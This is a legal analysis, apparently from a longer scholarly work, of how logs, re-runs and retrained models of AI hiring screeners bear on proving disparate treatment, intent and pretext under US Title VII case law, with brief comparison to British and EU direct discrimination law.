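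No court decided whether iTutorGroup had broken the law. The company denied the allegations and agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000 and let people it had allegedly rejected for their age reapply. The law firm Akin Gump notes that iTutorGroup treated its tutors as independent contractors, whom the age statute does not protect. Even if re-running the decisions with only age changed had proved that age caused the rejections, the company could still have raised that defense. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) describes this as the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring, although a person could have applied the alleged rule using only birth dates.

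An employer might have better grounds for using a protected trait. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) concerned a pension fund with about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. The department made women pay 14.84 percent more than comparable men because women live longer on average, which makes their pensions cost more. The Court accepted that women as a class outlive men.

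The U.S. Supreme Court still found a violation of Title VII, because the department would have treated each woman differently but for her sex. The department said it had relied on longevity, not sex, but there was no evidence that it used anything except sex to calculate the 14.84 percent. The Court wrote that "[e]ven a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying a person whom it does not fit. If a job requires height, an employer may not turn away a tall woman because women are shorter on average.

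Chief Justice Warren Burger, in dissent, argued that pensions were different because an employer can measure an applicant's strength, but nobody can tell in advance when a particular employee will die, so the fund had to rely on groups. The majority replied that many employment decisions concern individual outcomes that no one can predict, and that Title VII forbids predicting them from sex. That reply applies directly to a hiring model. If women in the training data left sooner and the model gives sex a weight of −0.02, the employer cannot defend the weight by showing that it is accurate. The employer could still argue that it did not intend to use sex, since the training procedure picked the weight.

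The same rule creates a problem for a model that uses a protected trait to correct a bias. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that requires letters from teachers, some of whom write weaker letters for Black students. A model that includes race could detect that those students later earn better grades than their letters predicted and raise their scores, which a model without race could not do. Re-running the decision with a different race would change the prediction, just as it would in a system built to exclude Black students. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the legal result is not entirely clear. *Manhart* gives a reason for caution, because the Court gave no weight to the department's wish to treat men and women equally as groups.

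### When the system never receives the trait

The stockroom formula has no field for sex. If an expert added one, set it to "male" for all 1,000 women and re-ran the 2,000 applications, no decision would change. This proves very little, because the formula doesn't use that field.

*Bostock* shows why a court should not stop at changing a race or sex field in the log. The employers argued that a company could refuse gay applicants without ever learning their sex, by having them tick a box and hiding everything else. The U.S. Supreme Court answered with the example of a form with a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic." An employer that rejects everyone who ticks it breaks the law, even if it never learns which applicants are Black. The log for such a system would have no race field, so the expert would have to change the applicant's race first and then fill in the form again.

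Unlike that box, a career gap can be defined without mentioning sex. The formula also subtracts 0.10 from the scores of men with gaps, so a man with our applicant's record would score 0.53 too. The Court distinguished traits bound up with sex by definition from those "related to sex in some vague sense," and a career gap belongs in the second group. On this test, her sex is not a but-for cause of her rejection, although the gap is.

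### What makes an input a proxy

Suppose that 10 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women who applied have a career gap of more than six months. Of the 500 applicants with a gap, 100 are men and 400 are women, so 80 percent are women. Of the 1,500 applicants without a gap, 40 percent are women. Someone who guessed "woman" for every applicant with a gap and "man" for everyone else would be right for 1,300 of the 2,000, or 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

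In the broad sense, an input X is a proxy for a trait A if knowing X changes the probability of A:

P(A | X) ≠ P(A)

The career gap meets this definition, but so do height, hobbies and almost everything else on a résumé. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025), a study of 15 US enforcement actions, describes disparate treatment as including algorithms that treat groups differently based on protected attributes "or their proxies." If proxies are defined this broadly, that description would cover nearly every hiring model in use.

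Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz give a narrower definition in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). For them, proxy discrimination is a neutral practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the employer at least partly because it does so. An input can correlate with sex for any of these reasons:

- The employer chose it to exclude women. Someone who knew the figures of 10 and 40 percent could adopt the gap deduction for that purpose, and proving it takes evidence of what that person intended.
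- Training gave it weight because it predicts sex, and sex predicts the outcome in the training data. Nobody need have intended this.
- It predicts how well people do the job, whatever their sex, and one sex happens to have it more often.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers the first two but not the third, in which the employer would want the input even if it were equally common among men and women.

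The screener alone may not show which of these an employer has. Suppose two hypothetical firms each train a model to predict whether a supervisor rated a worker "good." Each firm uses data on 2,000 past workers, half of them women, with gaps as common as they are among the stockroom applicants.

| Share rated "good" | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, men | 80% | 80% |
| Firm A, women | 60% | 60% |
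| Firm A, everyone | 64% | 72% |
| Firm B, men | 64% | 72% |
| Firm B, women | 64% | 72% |
| Firm B, everyone | 64% | 72% |

If the training data omit sex, the procedure can use only the "everyone" rows, which are identical for the two firms. Both firms therefore get the same model, in which a gap lowers the predicted chance of a good rating by 8 points, and every re-run gives the same result at both. At Firm A, however, a gap makes no difference to the ratings of men or of women. It lowers the prediction only because most people with gaps are women and supervisors gave women lower ratings. At Firm B, workers with gaps got lower ratings whatever their sex.

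To tell the firms apart, the expert has to add sex to the training data and retrain the model. At Firm A the weight on the gap then falls to zero and sex accounts for a 20-point difference, while at Firm B the gap keeps its 8 points and sex gets no weight. An expert can do this only if the records include the workers' sex. Real data usually mix the two patterns.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest a similar method as a remedy, which would require models to isolate the predictive power of inputs that are not legally suspect. Firm A could train its model with sex included, then score every applicant as if sex were the same for all. Everyone would get the average prediction of 70 percent, and the gap would no longer count against anyone. They warn that deleting an obvious proxy does little good, because the model will rely on less obvious ones. If Firm A deleted the gap field, a model could recover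 some of the same information from years of experience and the date an applicant left school.

US fair lending law has traditionally examined the inputs to a decision. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Talia Gillis argues that regulators should examine outcomes instead. She simulated a lender that prices mortgages with machine learning and found that removing protected traits did not stop the model from using the same information, because so many other inputs correlate with them. She also found that including a protected trait can reduce disparities. She argues that deleting proxies, limiting models to approved inputs and statistically neutralizing the trait all fail to achieve their own aims.

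The invented firms support her point about inputs, since they use the same inputs but have different reasons for their weights. Her remedy, an outcome test, is less useful to one rejected applicant because it compares groups. A woman who sues for disparate treatment has to show why the employer rejected her, and for that she needs the re-run and, at a firm like Firm A, the retrained model.

### When a model can pick up the trait from free text

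A first name, a pronoun or membership in a women's rugby club can signal an applicant's race or sex even when the résumé states neither. Employers increasingly use large language models to read entire résumés. Researchers test these models by changing the name on a résumé, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did to test employers.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews early studies from 2024, whose results conflict. One found that models writing hiring-decision emails favored White over Hispanic applicants, and that acceptance rates shifted with the wording of the prompt. Another found that three models for matching résumés to jobs favored names associated with women in only 11.1 percent of cases. A study of teaching applicants found moderate differences by race and gender.

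*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 entry-level US job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for every candidate in 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, said yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often. No later model significantly favored White names, and most favored Black names, by as much as 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favored men, while most of the later models favored women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

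For a lawsuit, the pairs matter more than the averages. A model's gap is the net result of flips in both directions:

| Model | Only the White name passed | Only the Black name passed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points for White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1,460 | about 2,180 | 3.01 points for Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | about 190 | about 350 | 0.67 points for Black names |

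Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names more than any other model Gao and colleagues tested. Yet it rejected a Black-named candidate while passing the same candidate under a White name more often than GPT-3.5 did. *Bostock* holds that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer cannot defend rejecting one woman by showing that it favors women overall. A rejected Black applicant whom the model would have passed under a White name could therefore have a claim, even if the model favors Black applicants on average.

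A single changed decision is weak proof, though. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and treated the answers as fixed, but hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at that setting. The decision may also depend on something odd about one name. An expert should test many names from each group and run each several times.

In the most recent test, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, assessed invented job applications, loan applications and emergency-room cases. The researchers put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically reliable difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no decisions, the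 gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points. The design could have missed small effects, and it used only names to signal group membership.

A candidate's position in the list affected the ranking at least as much as race or sex did. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two was not statistically reliable. The models always ranked the four candidates as equal when their résumés were identical except for the names, and also when the résumés differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness test 89 percent of the time. An expert who gives a model one résumé under several names at once will therefore probably learn nothing. It is better to change the name within the original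 list of candidates and run each version separately.

The employer's own prompt also matters. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models showed little bias on simple hiring tests when the prompt told them not to discriminate. When the researchers kept that instruction but added a company's name and location, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Under *Ames*, a white or male applicant could sue over such a gap on the same terms as anyone else. A vendor's audit with a generic prompt would not have revealed the gap, so the expert needs the prompt the employer used.

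Removing names from résumés does not remove every signal of race. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added one line about membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mainly white. That line biased the language models' decisions, and the models' written reasons showed no sign of the bias. A college also conveys prestige and location, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. Their main evidence that race was responsible is that the gap between the two groups of résumés shrank when they edited the models' internal representation of race.

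Keita and colleagues' experiment shows how much the result depends on what the expert changes. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The versions differed in name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Every model gave men the higher average salary, by between 0.98 and 2.82 percent. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers kept the descriptions the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Where that made a detectable difference, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. If a real woman had described herself as "empathetic," an expert would have to decide whether to change the word to "decisive" in the male version.

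### Can anyone change only her sex?

Some scholars think the but-for test itself makes no sense. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the test treats race as a trait that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. In her view, race is a social category made up in part of a person's name, neighborhood, schooling and treatment by others. An expert who changes only the skin color or the box on the form therefore leaves most of what race means unchanged, while changing everything that goes with it produces a different person, so the comparison no longer isolates one cause.

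Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply a similar argument to sex in machine learning. Researchers often draw a diagram with an arrow from sex to a career gap, which assumes that one can change either while leaving the other alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that some of the facts in such diagrams are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society, rather than effects of being one. If they are right, whether to hold a fact fixed depends on what fair treatment requires, which data cannot settle.

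The log supports two calculations equally well in the stockroom applicant's case. If the expert changes only her sex and keeps the gap in her record, the score stays at 0.53 and sex makes no difference. If the expert also gives her the typical record of the men who applied, the gap probably disappears, since only 10 percent of them had one. Her score then rises to 0.63, and she gets an interview.

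In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court had to choose which facts to hold fixed when applying the but-for test, and it did not abandon the test. The employers argued that changing Gerald Bostock's sex would also change his sexual orientation, because a woman attracted to men is not gay. To isolate sex, they said, the Court should compare him with a lesbian, whom the county would also have fired. The Court instead held his attraction to men fixed and let his sexual orientation change. It pointed out that the employers' method would excuse a company that hired only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries, because the company could compare a woman who wanted to be a mechanic with a man who wanted to be a secretary and say that it would reject both.

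This answers the claim that courts cannot use the test. It does less to answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the majority chose what to hold fixed by interpreting the statute, which is roughly how Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say such choices have to be made. Their objection has little force against iTutorGroup's alleged rule, because the birth date was a single field and the complaint was entirely about how the software responded to it. The objection is stronger for résumés, so the expert should report several re-runs, such as one that changes only the name and another that also changes pronouns and memberships, and state exactly what each one changed.

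The argument for changing only the applicant's sex and keeping the proxy is strongest when the proxy is a career gap. Under Title VII, keeping the gap is the natural comparison for disparate treatment, because the employer treated men with gaps the same way. A woman who objects that women are four times as likely to have a gap can bring a disparate impact claim, which does not require her to say what she would have been like as a man.

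## Intent and pretext: what the record shows about people's purposes

When an expert changes only the applicant's sex to male and re-runs the stockroom application, the score stays at 0.53. The applicant can still claim disparate treatment if the employer adopted the career-gap deduction to keep women out. To prove that, she needs evidence of why someone added the deduction, which re-running the formula cannot provide.

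### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The usual definition of a discriminatory purpose comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked all veterans who passed a civil service exam above everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney, a nonveteran, earned the second-highest score on one exam, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known whom the law would favor. Feeney argued that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions.

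The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a decision-maker has a discriminatory purpose only if it chooses a course of action at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The law preferred veterans to non-veterans of both sexes, and the Court found no sign that legislators had wanted to disadvantage women. Courts must try to determine whether a decision-maker had such a purpose, a task Kleinberg and colleagues call exceedingly challenging.

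*Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) drew a similar line in an employment case. The company fired a 62-year-old employee a few weeks before his pension would have vested. The Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, because an employer can consider years of service without considering age, even though workers with long service tend to be older. It left open the possibility that using pension status as a stand-in for age would be discrimination. Similarly, a deduction for a career gap violates the disparate treatment rule if the employer used gaps to identify women, but not if its concern was the gaps themselves.

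*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) lists the kinds of evidence that can reveal such a purpose. A suburb of Chicago had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing for people with low and moderate incomes. The challengers failed to prove a racial motive, but courts still use the list, including in employment cases. Each item has a counterpart in the records an employer may keep about a screening system:

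| Evidence of purpose | What an employer's records might contain |
|---|---|
| The effect of the decision | Pass rates for men and women under each version |
| Historical background | Earlier complaints, or earlier rules that kept women out |
| The events leading up to the decision | The version history, and what happened just before a change |
| Departures from the usual procedure | A weight someone set by hand when training set the others |
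| Departures from the usual priorities | A target outcome that the employer has never rewarded |
| Statements made at the time | Emails, meeting notes, comments in the code, prompts |

Suppose version 2 of the stockroom formula did not deduct points for gaps in employment, and women made up most of the people it passed in its last month. A supervisor wrote to the developer that this group would "all be off on leave within a year." A week later the developer released version 3, which added the deduction, and skipped the usual trial on past applicants. These records would be strong evidence that someone wanted the deduction because it would exclude women. But the developer might instead have added the same deduction after a study found that people returning from long gaps needed more training. The employer would then have had a lawful purpose, even though version 3 would give every applicant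 the same score in both cases.

The choice of target outcome can also reveal a purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that trains its system to predict on-time attendance because it wants to discriminate. In court, the firm says it values attendance most, but years of performance reviews and promotions show that it has been rewarding something else. They regard this contradiction as a "smoking gun" that is much easier to obtain than a confession. But the contradiction can also be innocent, since a developer who never read the reviews might have picked attendance because the company had good data on it.

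An employer could also discriminate intentionally through the training data. In another of the paper's examples, a firm temporarily hires only its least productive minority applicants so that a system trained on their records will predict that minority workers perform badly. The system's weights would accurately summarize those records. The evidence of intent would be in the earlier hiring decisions, which a log started when the system went live would not cover.

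### Whose purpose counts

A weight has no purpose, so a court has to look for one among the people who built, bought or used the system.

The employer's managers choose the outcome, the pass mark and, if the system is a general-purpose language model, the prompt. A prompt is an instruction in ordinary English with a date attached. An employer who tells the model to find "someone with energy who will fit in with a young team" has created the kind of written statement that plaintiffs in age cases rarely get.

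A developer leaves behind code, a version history and often the results of tests on versions the company never released. If a staff developer added a deduction to exclude women, the company would probably be liable even if its executives did not know.

A vendor's purpose is harder to attribute to the employer. Suppose a vendor picked neutral-looking inputs that favor men because one large customer wanted men, and a stockroom owner then bought the same product without knowing this. The owner's only purpose was to fill jobs. Whether the vendor's purpose counts against the owner would depend on whether the vendor acted as the owner's agent. *Mobley v. Workday* raises the related question of whether a vendor can itself be liable. The applicant's case is also harder to prove because the owner has her log entry and the vendor has the emails that explain it.

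When a reviewer overrides the system, the log records a name, a time and usually a typed reason. That reason deserves no more trust than any other account people give of their own motives. Approvals of the system's decisions can be informative too. If a log shows that reviewers spent four seconds on each rejected file, the company will struggle to argue that their judgment was the real reason for the rejections. However, an eye-tracking study that Kleinberg and colleagues cite found that human recruiters spend an average of only six seconds on a résumé.

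### The same choice made by a manager and by a model

Kleinberg and colleagues test their view of intent on pairs of cases. In one case, a firm that wants to maximize sales prefers white applicants because it finds that its customers buy more from white salespeople. In another, a firm that wants managers who will stay prefers men because it finds that women more often leave within five years. Both firms commit disparate treatment.

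The paper then supposes that each firm uses an algorithm designed only to find the people who will sell the most or stay the longest. The sales firm's algorithm prefers white applicants because customers do, and the other firm's prefers men because they stay longer. The paper argues that the underlying law is the same as before and only the proof changes.

If a system receives race or sex as an input, its training records make that far easier to prove than a manager's private preference. Disparate treatment may also occur when the system never had access to race or sex, and investigators can use the stored data, outcome and screening algorithm to find out. For example, an expert could add race to a sales firm's training data, retrain the model and see whether the other inputs lose their weight.

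That experiment would show how the inputs affected the model's output, but not anyone's purpose. A manager who prefers white salespeople knows he is using race, but a firm that uses a model to predict sales may not know the model is inferring race from schools and neighborhoods. A firm cannot act because of an effect it knows nothing about. The paper itself says elsewhere that a hidden proxy bears more clearly on disparate impact than on disparate treatment.

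The firm's case becomes much more like the manager's once an audit shows the firm that its model works partly by picking out white applicants. If the firm then keeps the model to increase sales, it is using race as a means to that end, as the manager did.

### The three steps with a log in evidence

Most plaintiffs have no telling email and rely on the three steps of *McDonnell Douglas*. A log affects each step differently.

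To establish a prima facie case, an applicant can use the log to prove that she applied, what experience she had and that the system rejected her. She should be able to rely on the qualifications in the advertisement, even if she scored below the pass mark of 0.60. In *Wexler v. White's Fine Furniture* (2003), a federal appeals court held that judges may not use the employer's stated reason to defeat the prima facie case, and the pass mark is part of that reason. If courts accepted an employer's argument that anyone below the pass mark is unqualified, no applicant whom a screener rejected could establish a prima facie case.

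Plaintiffs often fail because they cannot find a comparator, someone outside their group whom the employer treated better in a similar situation. Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit* reports on a teacher who claimed his school fired him because of his ancestry. He lost because he had not shown that teachers of other races received better treatment, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. The stockroom log would list all 2,000 applicants with their qualifications and results.

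Comparing scores will often show nothing useful, because a fixed formula gives the same score to every applicant with the same inputs. The useful comparisons are among the overrides. Suppose 300 applicants, half of them women, scored between 0.50 and 0.59, below the cutoff, and a manager passed 27 men and three women from that group. If he had picked 30 at random, the chance of getting three women or fewer would be less than one in 200,000. He may have had a reason unrelated to sex that happened to favor men, such as a need for forklift drivers, but the log also records who had a forklift certificate, so the plaintiff can check.

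### Is "the score was 0.53" a reason?

At the second step the employer must state a legitimate reason, which *Burdine* requires to be clear and reasonably specific. The employer might say only that the applicant scored 0.53 and needed 0.60.

There is a good case for accepting a score as the employer's reason for a decision. If nobody at the company considered anything else, the score did decide the outcome, and it is a clearer reason than "not the right fit." Under *Burdine*, misjudging applicants' qualifications does not in itself make an employer liable. Employers have long defended decisions by pointing to scores. *Utility worker ranked last for promotion sues over discrimination* (Santiago, 2026) describes a worker who was rated "Does not Meet" on half the criteria for a promotion, sued and lost.

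The argument against accepting a score as the employer's reason is that a score is a conclusion. *Burdine* requires a specific reason so that the plaintiff has a fair chance to show that it is a pretext, and she cannot rebut a bare number. In *Alvarado v. Texas Rangers* (2007), the state police had turned down a woman for a transfer to the Rangers because of her interview score. A federal appeals court held that the state had not met its burden because it gave no evidence of how or why the interviewers arrived at that score.

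In the stockroom case, the employer can meet this objection by producing the formula and the plaintiff's inputs, so that she can see she lost 0.10 for the gap and challenge that deduction. A learned model with millions of weights is more like the interview panel, and a rationale it writes for its own score may not describe how it reached that score. The employer is better off with a model in one respect, because nobody can re-run an interview, but the plaintiff's expert can resubmit her application to the stored model with one fact changed. A court that cares about her chance to show pretext could reasonably accept the score if the employer lets her test the system and reject it otherwise.

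Critics object to the second step even in cases that don't involve algorithms. Sandra Sperino, who studies discrimination law at the University of Missouri, says that courts give legal effect to reasons that employers have not fully proved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*. An employer with a log can prove what score the algorithm gave, rather than only stating it.

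### When the stated reason is true

At the third step, the plaintiff can show pretext by persuading the court that a discriminatory reason more likely motivated the employer, or by showing that the employer's explanation is not credible. *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000) held that a prima facie case combined with evidence that the explanation is false may be enough for a jury to find discrimination.

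Logs are very useful for exposing false explanations. Suppose the hiring manager testifies that he compared our applicant with the successful candidates and found them stronger. The log shows that he made no such comparison, because the formula rejected her for scoring below a fixed mark before anyone saw her file. A jury could conclude that he was hiding something, or that he did not understand the company's software. Under *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a judge or jury may disbelieve the employer's explanation and still find no discrimination.

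If the employer's stated reason is the formula recorded in the log, the third step, proving pretext, becomes much harder for the plaintiff. She cannot prove that the formula was not the real reason, because it was. She has to argue that the employer adopted the formula as a cover for discrimination, and for that she again needs the version history and the emails.

Plaintiffs must also contend with the honest-belief rule, which many federal appeals courts apply. Under this rule, an employer that sincerely relied on a reason has not used it as a pretext, even if the reason was mistaken. If software misread a woman's résumé and recorded a two-month gap as fourteen months, the log would prove the error, but the error would not prove discrimination if the company trusted the software.

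The honest-belief rule assumes that someone held a belief about the applicant. If no one at the company looked at her file, the company believed only that its system generally worked. In *Smith v. Chrysler Corp.* (1998), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required an employer to show that it reasonably relied on the particular facts it had when it made its decision. Under that version of the rule, a company that never checked how often its software misread dates would have trouble claiming an honest belief about any one applicant.

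The cat's-paw theory covers cases where the person who makes a decision has no bad motive but someone who influenced it does. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors resented an employee's duties in the Army Reserve. One had issued him a disciplinary warning, and the other reported that he had violated it. A vice president who did not share their hostility reviewed his personnel file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, acting from a forbidden motive, does something intended to get an employee fired or otherwise penalized, and that act is a proximate cause of the penalty. The case concerned a statute that protects members of the military, but the Court called that statute very similar to Title VII.

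A screening system can resemble the vice president in *Staub*. Suppose a supervisor has marked women down for years, and a model trained on his ratings now rejects a woman he has never heard of. His bias contributed to the result, and an expert may be able to prove that by retraining the model without his ratings. But *Staub* requires him to have intended an adverse action, and he intended nothing about her or about hiring, so extending the theory to her case would be a stretch. The theory fits much better if he gave a current employee a false rating, knowing that the company's promotion software would use it.

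### Knowing about a disparity and keeping the system

A company that monitors its screener will often find that women pass at a lower rate than men. If it keeps using the screener, a plaintiff may argue that the company now intends that result.

Under *Feeney*, knowing that a system causes harm is not complete proof of discriminatory intent, since a decision-maker may accept the harm for the sake of something else. The opinion also covers a decision-maker who "reaffirmed" a course of action because of its effects, so the test applies to a later decision to keep a system as well as the original decision to adopt it. In *Columbus Board of Education v. Penick*, decided the same year, the Court said that foreseeable and anticipated effects are relevant evidence of a forbidden purpose, though not conclusive alone.

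How much a company's knowledge proves depends on what it learned. At the invented Firm A, a career gap mattered only as a sign that a worker was a woman, while at Firm B it predicted ratings equally well for both sexes. If both firms learn this by retraining their models and still keep the deduction for career gaps, Firm B can explain that it wants the prediction despite the disparity. Firm A knows the deduction is useful only because it falls on women. If it has no other reason for keeping the deduction, a jury could infer that it acted because of sex.

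This gives companies a reason not to run the test, since a firm that never runs it never learns the result. But ignorance does not protect the firm against a disparate impact claim, which requires no proof of what anyone knew.

### Whether courts still need the three steps

In recent years, the *McDonnell Douglas* steps have mattered most at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial because no genuine dispute about the facts remains. In *Ames*, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed without deciding that they apply there. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately to say that he seriously doubts it. He objected that:

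- the steps ask the plaintiff to prove pretext, when at summary judgment she only has to show a genuine dispute
- they miss other ways to win, such as proving that sex was a motivating factor alongside a genuine business reason
- they force courts to separate direct evidence from circumstantial evidence, which other civil cases do not require
- judges have found them confusing for fifty years

He added that courts and litigants are free to do without them, because the Court has never required anyone to use them.

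Corbett's *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) disputes part of this. The Court has used the framework when reviewing whether evidence was sufficient for a jury, as in *Reeves*, and in *Comcast* it described the framework as a tool for assessing claims, "typically at summary judgment." But Corbett agrees that many courts demand too much of plaintiffs at summary judgment, and he thinks a plaintiff should always survive it by offering enough evidence that a protected trait was a motivating factor. He expects more cases would settle or go to trial if the Court dropped the framework.

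Some courts already allow another route. In 2011 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that an employee can avoid summary judgment with a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence. It relied on this idea again in *Ismael v. Roundtree* in December 2025. A deputy sheriff said his department had fired him for complaining of harassment, while the department said he had misused a patrol car. The trial judge ruled against him because he had not proved that this explanation was a pretext for retaliation. The appeals court reversed and told the judge to consider all the evidence together. The legal blog Employment Law Worldview calls the mosaic a substantially more relaxed test and notes that the Seventh Circuit rejected it in 2016. Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* reads *Ismael* as treating the mosaic as shorthand for the ordinary rule that judges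 look at the whole record, rather than as a separate test.

The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to reconsider the McDonnell Douglas framework. On January 12, 2026, it refused without comment or dissent to hear *Licinio v. New York*, whose petitioner argued that the framework denies employees their day in court. The Court had not asked the other side to respond, according to Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*. Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test* reported that two more petitions asking the Court to abandon the framework were pending in September. The Court also turned away a Black career counselor who asked it to revisit the framework (Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* describes her claim). For now, courts still use the framework's steps, but the weight they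 give them varies across the country.

A full record weakens the case for using the three-step *McDonnell Douglas* framework. The inference at the first step rests on *Furnco*'s observation that unexplained rejections are probably discriminatory, but a logged rejection has an explanation from the start. The framework also does not apply when the plaintiff has direct evidence, such as a log showing a deduction of 0.03 for women. If the log instead shows that a neutral formula decided her case, the court does not need three steps to find the cause of her rejection.

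The steps could still be useful for examining the system's design. A plaintiff might show that the gap deduction excluded her and many other women and that the job doesn't obviously call for it. The employer would then have to say why it chose the deduction, and she could test that answer against the version history. No court has to apply the steps this way, and a judge who follows the mosaic approach could weigh the same evidence without them. But an employer that must explain the deduction has to identify who chose it or admit that nobody did.

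### When the record shows an employer correcting for bias

An employer that looks for bias and removes it also creates records, and those records may show that it made a decision because of race or sex.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. No Black candidate scored high enough to fill any of the posts then vacant, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that the city had discarded the results because of race and lacked the "strong basis in evidence" needed to justify doing so, namely evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had kept them.

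Under the Court's reading, Title VII lets an employer consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while it designs a test. Once people have taken the test under known rules, the employer may not throw out the results because of the test takers' race without that strong basis in evidence. Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex.

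The log's timestamps will therefore matter a great deal. If the stockroom company compares several formulas on last year's applicants and adopts the one without the gap deduction, it is designing a test. If it sees this year's results, deletes the deduction and scores everyone again because too few women passed, its conduct looks much more like New Haven's, and a man who loses his place could use the log to prove it.

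A model that uses a protected trait to correct a bias is in an even weaker position. The log of the college model that corrects for teachers' weaker letters about Black students would show that the same letter counted differently depending on the applicant's race. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions with data on a national sample of teenagers and found that a model with access to race could admit substantially more minority students without lowering average grades. They wrote in 2019, when the Supreme Court still allowed colleges to consider race for the sake of diversity. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

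*Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) govern affirmative action in employment. Both upheld voluntary plans to correct imbalances in jobs that had traditionally excluded Black workers or women. Corbett notes that the *Harvard* decision does not govern this area, but that the Court may revisit the two older cases. An employer that relies on them today should expect a court to read its records of the plan closely.

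The law is less clear when an employer picks a neutral criterion partly because it will change who gets through. *Feeney*'s test is the same whichever group loses, so a rejected man could argue that the company dropped the deduction because of its effect on men. The company would answer that it wanted to remove an unnecessary barrier. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights policy group, reports that the Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear a dispute over a Maryland county's race-neutral school admissions policies. The case concerns schools, but it could affect how courts view neutral rules with a demographic aim.

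### Direct discrimination in Britain and the European Union

British and European law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination does not require intent to discriminate.

The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Mr. and Mrs. James, both 61, went to a public swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state pension age, then 65 for men and 60 for women. She got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council wanted only to help pensioners, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that it had discriminated directly, because Mr. James would not have had to pay but for his sex. The European Court of Justice took a similar view in *Dekker* (1990), where a Dutch employer turned down a pregnant woman because its insurer would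 not cover her sick pay. Although the employer's reason was financial, the Court held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct discrimination, whether or not the employer was at fault.

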